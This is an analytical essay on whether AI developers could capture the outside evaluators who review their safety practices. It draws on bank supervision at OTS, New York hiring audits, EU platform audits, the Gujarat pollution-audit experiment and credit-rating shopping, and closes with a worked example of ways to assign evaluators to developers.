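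One idea in the negotiations was to forbid reviewers from working at two developers at once. This would protect secrets but make each reviewer more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

The prospect of renewal may influence evaluators even when no fee is involved. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably still be negotiating for better access while it writes its report on OpenAI. Apollo also has a relationship to protect, because it has published several pieces of research with OpenAI. Evaluators value deeper access highly, for good reasons, and could lose the next round of it if they write a harsh report. None of the reports from OpenAI's November pilots has appeared yet, so there is no evidence on whether this risk affects what evaluators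 write.

Hiring also ties evaluators to developers. Both recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and Bak-Coleman's examples include people who have moved from one to the other. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Developers have the most power over their own employees, on whom embedded evaluators rely for information. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its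 own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts may describe the same events, since a conversation with an evaluator can be part of a researcher's job and still break a confidentiality rule, especially if the rule is vague or the company applies it strictly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three went beyond what their work required. But other employees have now seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved contact with an outside evaluator.

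Five weeks later, OpenAI's pilot with Apollo began with a list of employees whom the evaluators could approach. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

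## Checking whether the OTS conditions hold for AI evaluators

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

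The comparison is fair on access, since the OCC has long kept full-time teams inside the largest banks, but it is much weaker on power. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and a bank regulation specialist, told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thought that if a developer chose its evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, the result would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC story.

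Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has had early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that evaluators have no veto. In his view, they can find risks the developer missed and make sure it knows about them before it releases a model.

OTS had the kind of power Hill described and still never issued a formal order about Washington Mutual's lending, so legal power does not guarantee that an examiner will be strict. But Washington Mutual could not dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI developer can dismiss its evaluators. Governments can also weaken a supervisor's powers. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* reports that the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, recently defended a rule that narrows what examiners can criticise, saying the aim was to focus supervision, not to dilute it. Even so, the government made that decision,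 not any one bank.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, proposing legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. Until such a law exists, developers set the terms on which outsiders examine them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow down.

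### Eight conditions compared

The table compares OTS's operating conditions with those of AI evaluators at the end of 2026. The last column gives the likely effect on capture in AI.

| Condition | OTS | AI evaluators | Capture in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients and fee dependence | 885 thrifts in 2004; the largest paid about 12 per cent of revenue in 2007 | A handful of developers; some evaluators take no fee | More likely where developers pay, because each would supply a large share of income |
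| Ease of leaving | A thrift needed a new charter | A developer can let an agreement lapse | More likely, because leaving is cheap |
| Legal power | Could issue orders and close a thrift | None | More likely, because access depends on goodwill |
| Secrecy of findings | Grades and reports were confidential | Evaluators publish, but developers can often redact | Less likely, because outsiders can judge some of the work |
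| Second supervisor | The FDIC, which OTS kept at a distance | Several evaluators at one developer, mostly studying different things | Slightly less likely, because one may notice what another left out |
| Public insurer bearing losses | The FDIC's insurance fund | None | More likely, because no outside body has to pay for an evaluator's leniency |
| Agreed standards | Capital ratios, a handbook and a five-point scale | Few, and they change quickly | More likely, because a developer can dispute most judgments |
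| Reputation as an asset | A lenient agency kept its legal role for years | An evaluator that nobody believes has little to offer | Less likely, unless the developer only wants a certificate |

An evaluator funded by fees from leading developers would find it hard to avoid depending on each of them, because there are so few. METR lists five that it has worked with: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If five developers split an evaluator's budget equally, each would supply 20 per cent. The evaluator would need nine equal payers to depend less on each one than OTS did on Washington Mutual. METR takes no fees and so avoids this problem, but it still relies on these companies for access and free use of their models.

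A developer can also leave its evaluator more easily than a thrift could leave OTS. Washington Mutual's main alternatives to OTS were probably stricter, while a developer can go without an evaluator. In the formula for the cost of strictness, this raises the added chance that a strict evaluator loses the client. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to admit evaluators, and a company that dismissed one soon after a critical report would attract bad publicity. Renewing the agreement on narrower terms would be less conspicuous.

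An evaluator's lack of legal power also has an opposite effect, because a developer has little reason to capture an evaluator whose advice it can ignore. A published report is harder to ignore, so we should expect developers to put most of their pressure on its text.

Publication is the biggest difference in the evaluators' favour. The public could see neither the good grades the OTS gave Washington Mutual nor the criticism that seemed inconsistent with them. If an AI evaluator published a report that described serious problems at length and then concluded that all was well, somebody would notice. This protection weakens as more of the report is redacted, and it disappears if the report goes only to the developer.

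Deposit insurance made risky growth easier for thrifts, but it also gave the FDIC a strong reason to watch them, because its fund would have to pay if they failed. AI has no equivalent of the FDIC. A developer's shareholders and customers would bear some of the harm from a serious accident, but much of the harm from a large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would fall on people who had never dealt with the company.

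The lack of agreed standards may matter more than it first appears. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) warns in its standfirst that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. OTS examiners struggled to press Washington Mutual on matters of judgment, and an AI evaluator constantly has to make judgments, such as whether a model that behaved well in tests would behave well elsewhere.

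Concern for its reputation keeps an evaluator honest only if the people who choose it want an honest answer. A nonprofit such as METR would struggle to raise money if donors stopped believing its reports. But a developer that needs something to show investors may be content with an evaluator that is just credible enough to satisfy them.

Five of the eight conditions favour capture, at least for evaluators that developers pay, but some matter more than others. An evaluator that takes a developer's fees and reports to it privately is probably more vulnerable to capture than OTS was. One that takes no fee and publishes its findings has a good chance of being less vulnerable than OTS, although it still needs the developer's permission for access.

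### Four predictions

If developers are capturing their evaluators, we should see some of the things that happened at OTS:

1. The wording of reports softens between the draft and the published version. A Washington Mutual employee reported in 2006 that a colleague had persuaded OTS to reduce the severity of a finding.
2. Evaluators record problems but do not press them. OTS made 545 findings at Washington Mutual in six years, and the thrift kept its good grade for most of that time.
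3. The scope of an evaluation shrinks once it touches something sensitive. In 2007 OTS let FDIC staff into Washington Mutual but refused them the home-loan files.
4. A developer replaces an evaluator after a harsh report, or gives it less access next time. Countrywide moved to OTS when its existing supervisors had begun to take a harder look at its lending.

Each of these can also happen for good reasons. A developer's comments may correct a real mistake, and an evaluator may drop a subject because it lacks the time. One way to tell the difference is to check how often the changes favour the developer. If a developer's comments only correct errors, some of them should make a report harsher. If nearly every change over many reports favours the developer, error correction is a poor explanation.

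### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR provides the best early evidence, because it has publicly reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. On 20 October 2026 it published a short review of how Anthropic's August report dealt with misaligned models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR kept all its conclusions but made minor changes after hearing from the company, mainly to wording and clarity.

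That counts against the first prediction, but readers have to take METR's word for how minor the changes were. METR had earlier used a better method when it reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix setting out the differences between them (METR, 2026). Anyone who suspects that Anthropic persuaded METR to soften its verdict can therefore compare the two reviews.

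METR also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, and recommended that readers use the original. The review is relevant to the second prediction. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research supported it.

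METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the August report. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Serious criticism followed by a reassuring verdict looks a little like a grade of 2 from OTS. The resemblance is limited, because METR's review of the February report explained why METR accepted a conclusion that the report had failed to support, whereas OTS relied on current profits against the advice of its own handbook. METR also can't do anything stronger than publish its criticism.

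The dispute over the threshold centered on its requirement that the rate of progress double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

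METR had access to a longer, private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

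The public sentence was accurate if 1.97 was the right figure, but it left out the doubt about that figure. A threshold of exactly two gives a company a reason to describe 1.97 as less than two, much as the 10 per cent capital threshold gave IndyMac a reason to care about $18 million. IndyMac's case was more serious because it backdated a capital contribution, whereas Anthropic gave METR the fuller version. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

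METR therefore contradicted its host on an important point, but this was not a very hard test of its independence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September that AI was speeding up AI research dramatically, so METR's finding supported his public position. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The finding was also unlikely to frighten investors, because a company about to sell shares had little to lose from news that its models were improving faster than it had admitted. We would learn more from a report that gave Anthropic a reason to delay a profitable model.

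The third prediction has the most support. The assessment took more than eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, and around fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Outsiders would want to know that figure, and a company might not want to publish it.

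But one dropped check does not establish a pattern. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. It covered training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check, while OTS had no practice of making such disclosures to the public.

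Anthropic's redactions also narrowed the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders can see roughly how much is missing, but they cannot tell whether the missing evidence supports METR's estimate. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all. He also endorses a suggestion that Congress use its subpoena power, which METR and other private evaluators lack, to obtain the full version from Anthropic.

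The evidence so far on the fourth prediction points away from capture. METR criticised Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic later gave it much deeper access. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

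METR takes no fee, so its record can show whether dependence on access softens reports, but not how payment affects them. Accenture's work for Anthropic will be a better test of payment if enough of it becomes public. METR may also be an unusually favourable case, because a developer gains credibility by inviting a well-known critic and would lose some by ending its access.

### Hiring audits in New York City

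Companies in other fields have been paying for audits of their own algorithms for longer. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before it is used, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but either can pay for the audit.

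In the main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most successful group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

Very few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants and 18 audit reports, which means that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether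 its tool does. An employer whose audit went badly could also decide that the law did not cover its tool.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. It did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software makers and auditors settled these questions among themselves. This supports the idea that vague standards help the firms under examination, although 16 interviews cannot show how often they do.

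The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The auditors rechecked 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, 75 per cent did not reach the right place.

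The comptroller's comparison is the most informative of the three because two reviewers looked at the same companies. It shows that a second review can find many problems that the first one missed. It does not show that fees made anybody lenient, because the department that missed the problems was a city agency that did not depend on the employers for its income. The department apparently missed them through a lack of effort or expertise.

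None of these studies tests the paid auditors themselves. Testing them would require a second auditor to repeat their work on the same tool with the same data and compare the results.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires an annual audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the law prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. A firm may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or audit a company if, in the previous year, it sold that company other services related to the matters being audited.

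In April 2023 the European Commission designated the first 19 services that had to comply, and the first audit reports appeared in late 2024. The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so good results on other obligations cannot offset a failure. Several of the first reports contained negative conclusions, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of paid auditing, that an auditor will never fail a client that pays it.

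But a negative conclusion can concern a small matter. Some of the Act's obligations are almost mechanical, such as publishing a contact address or a report on deleted posts. Others require judgment, such as whether a platform has taken reasonable steps against risks to elections or children. Washington Mutual's case suggests that auditors will be firm about the mechanical obligations and more easily persuaded about the others. Researchers can test this by comparing the share of negative conclusions for each kind of obligation in the audit reports that companies must publish, though a difference could also mean that companies comply better with one kind than the other.

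The Act also provides a partial check on the auditors, because the Commission can investigate the same platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. If an auditor passed a platform on an obligation and the Commission later found that the platform had broken it over the same period, that would be a warning about the auditor. One such case could be an honest disagreement about a new law, but a series at the same auditing firm would be hard to excuse. However, the Commission chooses which platforms to investigate, so its cases cannot show how often auditors are wrong in general.

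Companies can remove confidential information from the published audit report, but they must send the full version to the Commission and their national regulator. Nobody has a similar right to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

### Forecasting from one agency

OTS is only one agency, and people study it because it failed. A fair test of fee funding would be to list supervisors that are and aren't funded by fees, then count the failures in each group. The fee-funded group would include the OCC, which Congress trusted enough to give it most of OTS's work.

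A single case like OTS can prove little about whether fees make examiners lenient. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that fees make examiners substantially more lenient. If OTS's record were three times as likely with that effect as without it, the probability would rise to 75 per cent. But a director who believed in light supervision would have produced much the same record without any fees, so the true ratio is probably much closer to one. With a ratio of 1.2, the probability rises only to about 55 per cent.

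The OTS history is more useful for deciding what to watch for than for making forecasts. OTS documents show what leniency looked like inside the agency, and the same signs could appear at an AI evaluator whatever the cause. But the documents give no basis for estimating what share of AI evaluators will be captured, or by when.

Signs of failed oversight can take years to become public. Washington Mutual turned to riskier loans in 2005, but OTS did not lower the thrift's grade until February 2008. Someone who judged OTS in 2006 by the losses at its largest thrift would have found nothing wrong. Embedded evaluation of AI developers is only a few months old, so the lack of a scandal so far is weak evidence that the arrangements work.

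## Choosing who selects the evaluator

Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate roles, and a developer can have either one without the other. Arguments about conflicts of interest often fail to distinguish them, because in most audit markets the examined firm does both.

| | The examined firm picks | Someone else picks |
|---|---|---|
| **The examined firm pays** | OTS and the OCC (through the choice of charter); New York's hiring audits; Accenture at Anthropic | The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight |
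| **Someone else pays** | METR at Anthropic | The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, described below |

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund doesn't remove their incentive to please developers if developers still choose their evaluators. Suppose the fund pays an evaluator $2 million for each developer it examines, and each developer chooses its evaluator from a list. An evaluator that annoys a developer still loses $2 million if the developer then chooses another evaluator, just as it would if the developer paid directly. The client's share in the formula for the cost of strictness should therefore include all income that depends on the client's decision, whoever provides it.

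Changing only who selects the evaluator goes further, at least in theory. If a developer cannot dismiss its evaluator or bargain over the fee, being strict does not increase the evaluator's risk of losing the client. Other kinds of influence remain, such as job offers and the lobbying that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used against their supervisor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

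Under the scheme, plants could shop around for auditors. They reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite apparently strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

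Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 of these under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

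1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 per plant.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

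The back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods. Late in the second year, they also checked a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the back-checkers' readings under both sets of rules.

| Result | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
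|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust and soot readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Ordinary auditors reported 93 per cent of dust and soot readings as within the legal limit, while back-checks at the same plants found 59 per cent over it. The auditors seem to have invented figures just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, that would pass without looking too good. The reform greatly reduced this practice but did not end it.

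In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. That figure depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping the most extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what a plant did only if it expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where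 a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### What the experiment leaves unknown

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately and expected some to fail alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee for themselves or share it with the plant. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won auditors clients. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

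There is limited evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The timing is consistent with the bonus causing the jump, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, where the plant still picked and paid them. This suggests that back-checks may help even without the other reforms, although the researchers call the evidence tentative.

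The experiment cannot separate the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses the auditor, because the reform took both roles away from the plant at once. The researchers also raised the money in the pool themselves, so we don't know whether plants would have paid into one. Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. For example, the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

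Auditors at the ordinary plants falsely passed 29 per cent of readings despite the old safeguards of certification, a three-year limit and the threat of losing their licence. The European Union's platform audits rely on similar rules, but with a ten-year limit. The Gujarat results suggest that such rules are weak when the examined firm chooses its auditor, though poor enforcement may be as much to blame as the rules.

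An AI evaluation is harder to check than a measurement of chimney emissions. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model to see whether it gets the same result, but no instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate overall. Randomly assigning evaluators doesn't require such an instrument, but back-checks and accuracy bonuses do.

### How bond issuers shopped for ratings

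A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. A bank that issues a security, such as a bundle of mortgages, chooses the rating agency and pays it. Minnesota senator Al Franken (2013) said in his speech *Credit Rating Agencies* that if Moody's would not give a security the top rating of AAA, the bank could take its business to Fitch or Standard & Poor's (S&P). One S&P official wrote of a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for certain property-linked securities "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". OTS faced the same pressure, because its clients could also leave.

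*Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess 2015) reports that the agencies also advised issuers on how to get higher ratings, and that the agencies earned about three times as much from rating mortgage securities as from ordinary bonds. It adds that 90 per cent of the mortgage securities rated in 2006 and 2007 later fell below investment grade, the level that many large investors must stick to. Issuers' shopping for ratings may not explain all of this, since an agency under no pressure could still have misjudged house prices.

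Two studies from 2011, summarised by Duflo and colleagues, come closer to isolating the conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, a pattern that different rating methods alone would not obviously explain. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercially minded ratings team, and the size of the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

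But an issuer neither pays nor chooses an investor-paid agency, so comparing one with an issuer-paid agency cannot show whether the harm comes from who pays the agency or from who chooses it. The Gujarat study has the same limitation.

### The Franken amendment

Franken and a Republican senator, Roger Wicker, proposed changing who selects the rating agency while leaving the fee alone. The Senate passed their amendment in May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reprinted the text in its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011).

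Under the plan, the issuer of a mortgage-backed or similar security had to apply to a new board for its first rating, rather than ask an agency directly. Most of the board's members would represent investors, and the board would select a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other method. It could send more work to agencies with a good record, but it could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. An agency could refuse a job if it explained why in writing. The issuer would still pay a reasonable fee, and could then buy further ratings from anyone, provided it told the public which rating was the assigned one.

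The amendment would have been a real test of having a rating agency chosen by a body that doesn't pay it, but it never became law. After an outcry from the rating industry, Congress replaced it in the final Dodd-Frank Act with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which allowed it to do nothing.

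The study came out in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it weighed an assignment system, changes to an existing programme for unpaid ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the SEC's staff wanted more research before any decision. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but in the end did not adopt the assignment system.

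It is easier to list the objections than to say which of them decided the matter:

- **Continued shopping.** An issuer unhappy with its assigned rating could buy a better one from another agency.
- **Few agencies.** The three largest had issued about 94 per cent of outstanding ratings on these securities. The study warned that some agencies might not take part, and that the market might not change much even if most did.
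- **Fees.** An agency with guaranteed work does not have to compete on price, so somebody has to set the fee. The SEC asked how anyone would know whether a fee was too high, or so low that the agency would skimp on the analysis.
- **Free speech.** The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued that the government cannot decide which newspaper covers a story and should not decide who gives an opinion on a bond.
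- **Disruption.** At the roundtable, an S&P representative warned that assignment could slow markets down and disrupt the flow of capital.

S&P's obvious interest in the existing system does not make the practical objections wrong. But none of the objections rested on evidence that assigned ratings would be less accurate, because nobody had tried assigning ratings. Dyess concluded that a board would bring bureaucracy and new conflicts of interest but was still the best option available.

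The programme for unpaid ratings required issuers to share their data so that agencies they had not hired could publish a second opinion, but it had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the study, Franken told the Senate. SEC commissioner Troy Paredes pointed out that publishing a negative rating nobody had asked for may not be the best way to win business from issuers. An AI evaluator with free access to a model would have the same reason not to publish a negative evaluation if it hoped for a contract from the developer. The SEC's 2014 rules for rating agencies covered areas such as disclosure of past performance, rating methods and outside checks on the assets behind a security, but issuers continued to choose their agencies.

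### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, three months before it hired Accenture, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation that included a version of assignment. The law would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Each would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months of enactment. The evaluator would read the company's latest risk report, unredacted, question the company, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report's main claims.

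Developers would still choose their evaluators under this basic requirement. Anthropic recognised that they might pick the least demanding one, which it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

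The proposal goes further than most companies would like, but it is brief and optional. The framework does not define a high-stakes case, set the length of an assignment or give grounds on which a developer could object. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, omits assignment.

The rating step is also weaker than its counterpart in Gujarat, where auditors earned more if a second measurement agreed with theirs. A government agency that grades public reasoning can reward a well-argued report that is wrong. It could also give an evaluator a lower grade because the developer redacted much of the report, though it could avoid this by reading the full version.

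One of the framework's enforcement options would let the government act, if necessary by blocking new models, when an evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, or did not get enough time and access. That would give a developer a reason to avoid a weak evaluator even if it could choose its own.

### Random, matched or made by a regulator

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do much the same job. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they are good at different things. An expert on engineered viruses may know little about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developer.

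A purely random draw is the hardest method to manipulate, because there is nobody to persuade. But it doesn't account for expertise, and it will sometimes assign a company an evaluator that has close ties to it. Such ties are common. For example, Maini points out that companies running private tests of language models often do business with the developers they test.

Under matching, a body independent of the developers pairs each developer with an evaluator that has the right skills and no conflict of interest. This uses scarce expertise well, but someone has to decide what each developer most needs examined. A company worried about its defences against hackers might argue that the evaluator should focus on biological risks instead.

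A regulator could instead use its own judgement to assign each evaluator. It could then consider confidential information, such as a recent accident, and tell a serious conflict of interest from a trivial one. But this gives the developer one office to lobby. The Bank Board used this kind of discretion when it took Lincoln Savings away from its San Francisco examiners, a change that suited the firm.

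Whichever method is used, a new evaluator needs time to set up. OpenAI promised outside access in September 2026, and Transluce's pilot was not due to start until early December. If setup takes three months, an evaluator that stays one year spends a quarter of its time on it, and one that stays three years spends a twelfth. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year where it is costly for an auditor to get to know a client. But a long stay can lead an evaluator to adopt the company's outlook. Replacing one or two evaluators a year, instead of all of them at once, would at least spread out the disruption.

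### An example with five developers and six evaluators

Suppose there are five developers, A to E. The most urgent question is about cyberattacks at A and E, biological weapons at B, loss of control at C, and automated AI research at D. Six evaluators are available, and each can evaluate one developer at a time.

| Evaluator | Speciality | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattacks | Sells other services to A |
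| 2 | Cyberattacks | None |
| 3 | Biological weapons | Founder owns shares in D |
| 4 | Loss of control | Receives large donations from E's staff |
| 5 | Loss of control | Director recently left C |
| 6 | Automated research | Helps customers install B's models |

There are 720 ways to assign a different evaluator to each of the five developers. Only one gives every developer a specialist without a conflict: evaluator 2 goes to developer A, 3 to B, 4 to C, 6 to D and 1 to E, leaving evaluator 5 unassigned.

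| Method | Developers with an unconflicted specialist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1 of 5 on average | 57% chance of at least one conflict |
| Random draw that excludes conflicts | 1.2 of 5 on average | Most evaluators work outside their speciality |
| Matching | 5 of 5 | The result is the same every time |
| Regulator's choice | Up to 5 of 5 | Developers can lobby the regulator |

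Excluding conflicts from the draw barely improves the fit, because most of the remaining combinations still put an evaluator in the wrong field. Matching by field solves that problem but removes all the randomness. Developer D would know it would get evaluator 6 every year, and the two would have good reason to stay on friendly terms, because nobody could replace 6 if they fell out.

Matching also gives developers a way to remove an evaluator. If Developer A thinks Evaluator 2 is too strict, it can offer Evaluator 2 a lucrative consulting contract. If Evaluator 2 accepts, it has a conflict, and Developer A has no eligible cyber specialist left. The assigning body must then waive a conflict or send someone who knows less about the subject. Evaluators in the pool should therefore have to turn down other work from any developer they might examine.

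The easiest improvement in this example is to remove conflicts of interest. If evaluator 1 stopped selling services to A, and enough time had passed since evaluator 5's director left C, four arrangements would be acceptable instead of one. The assigning body could pick one of the four at random, so A, C and E would no longer know which evaluator to expect. B and D would still get the same evaluator each time until someone trained more specialists in biology and automated research.

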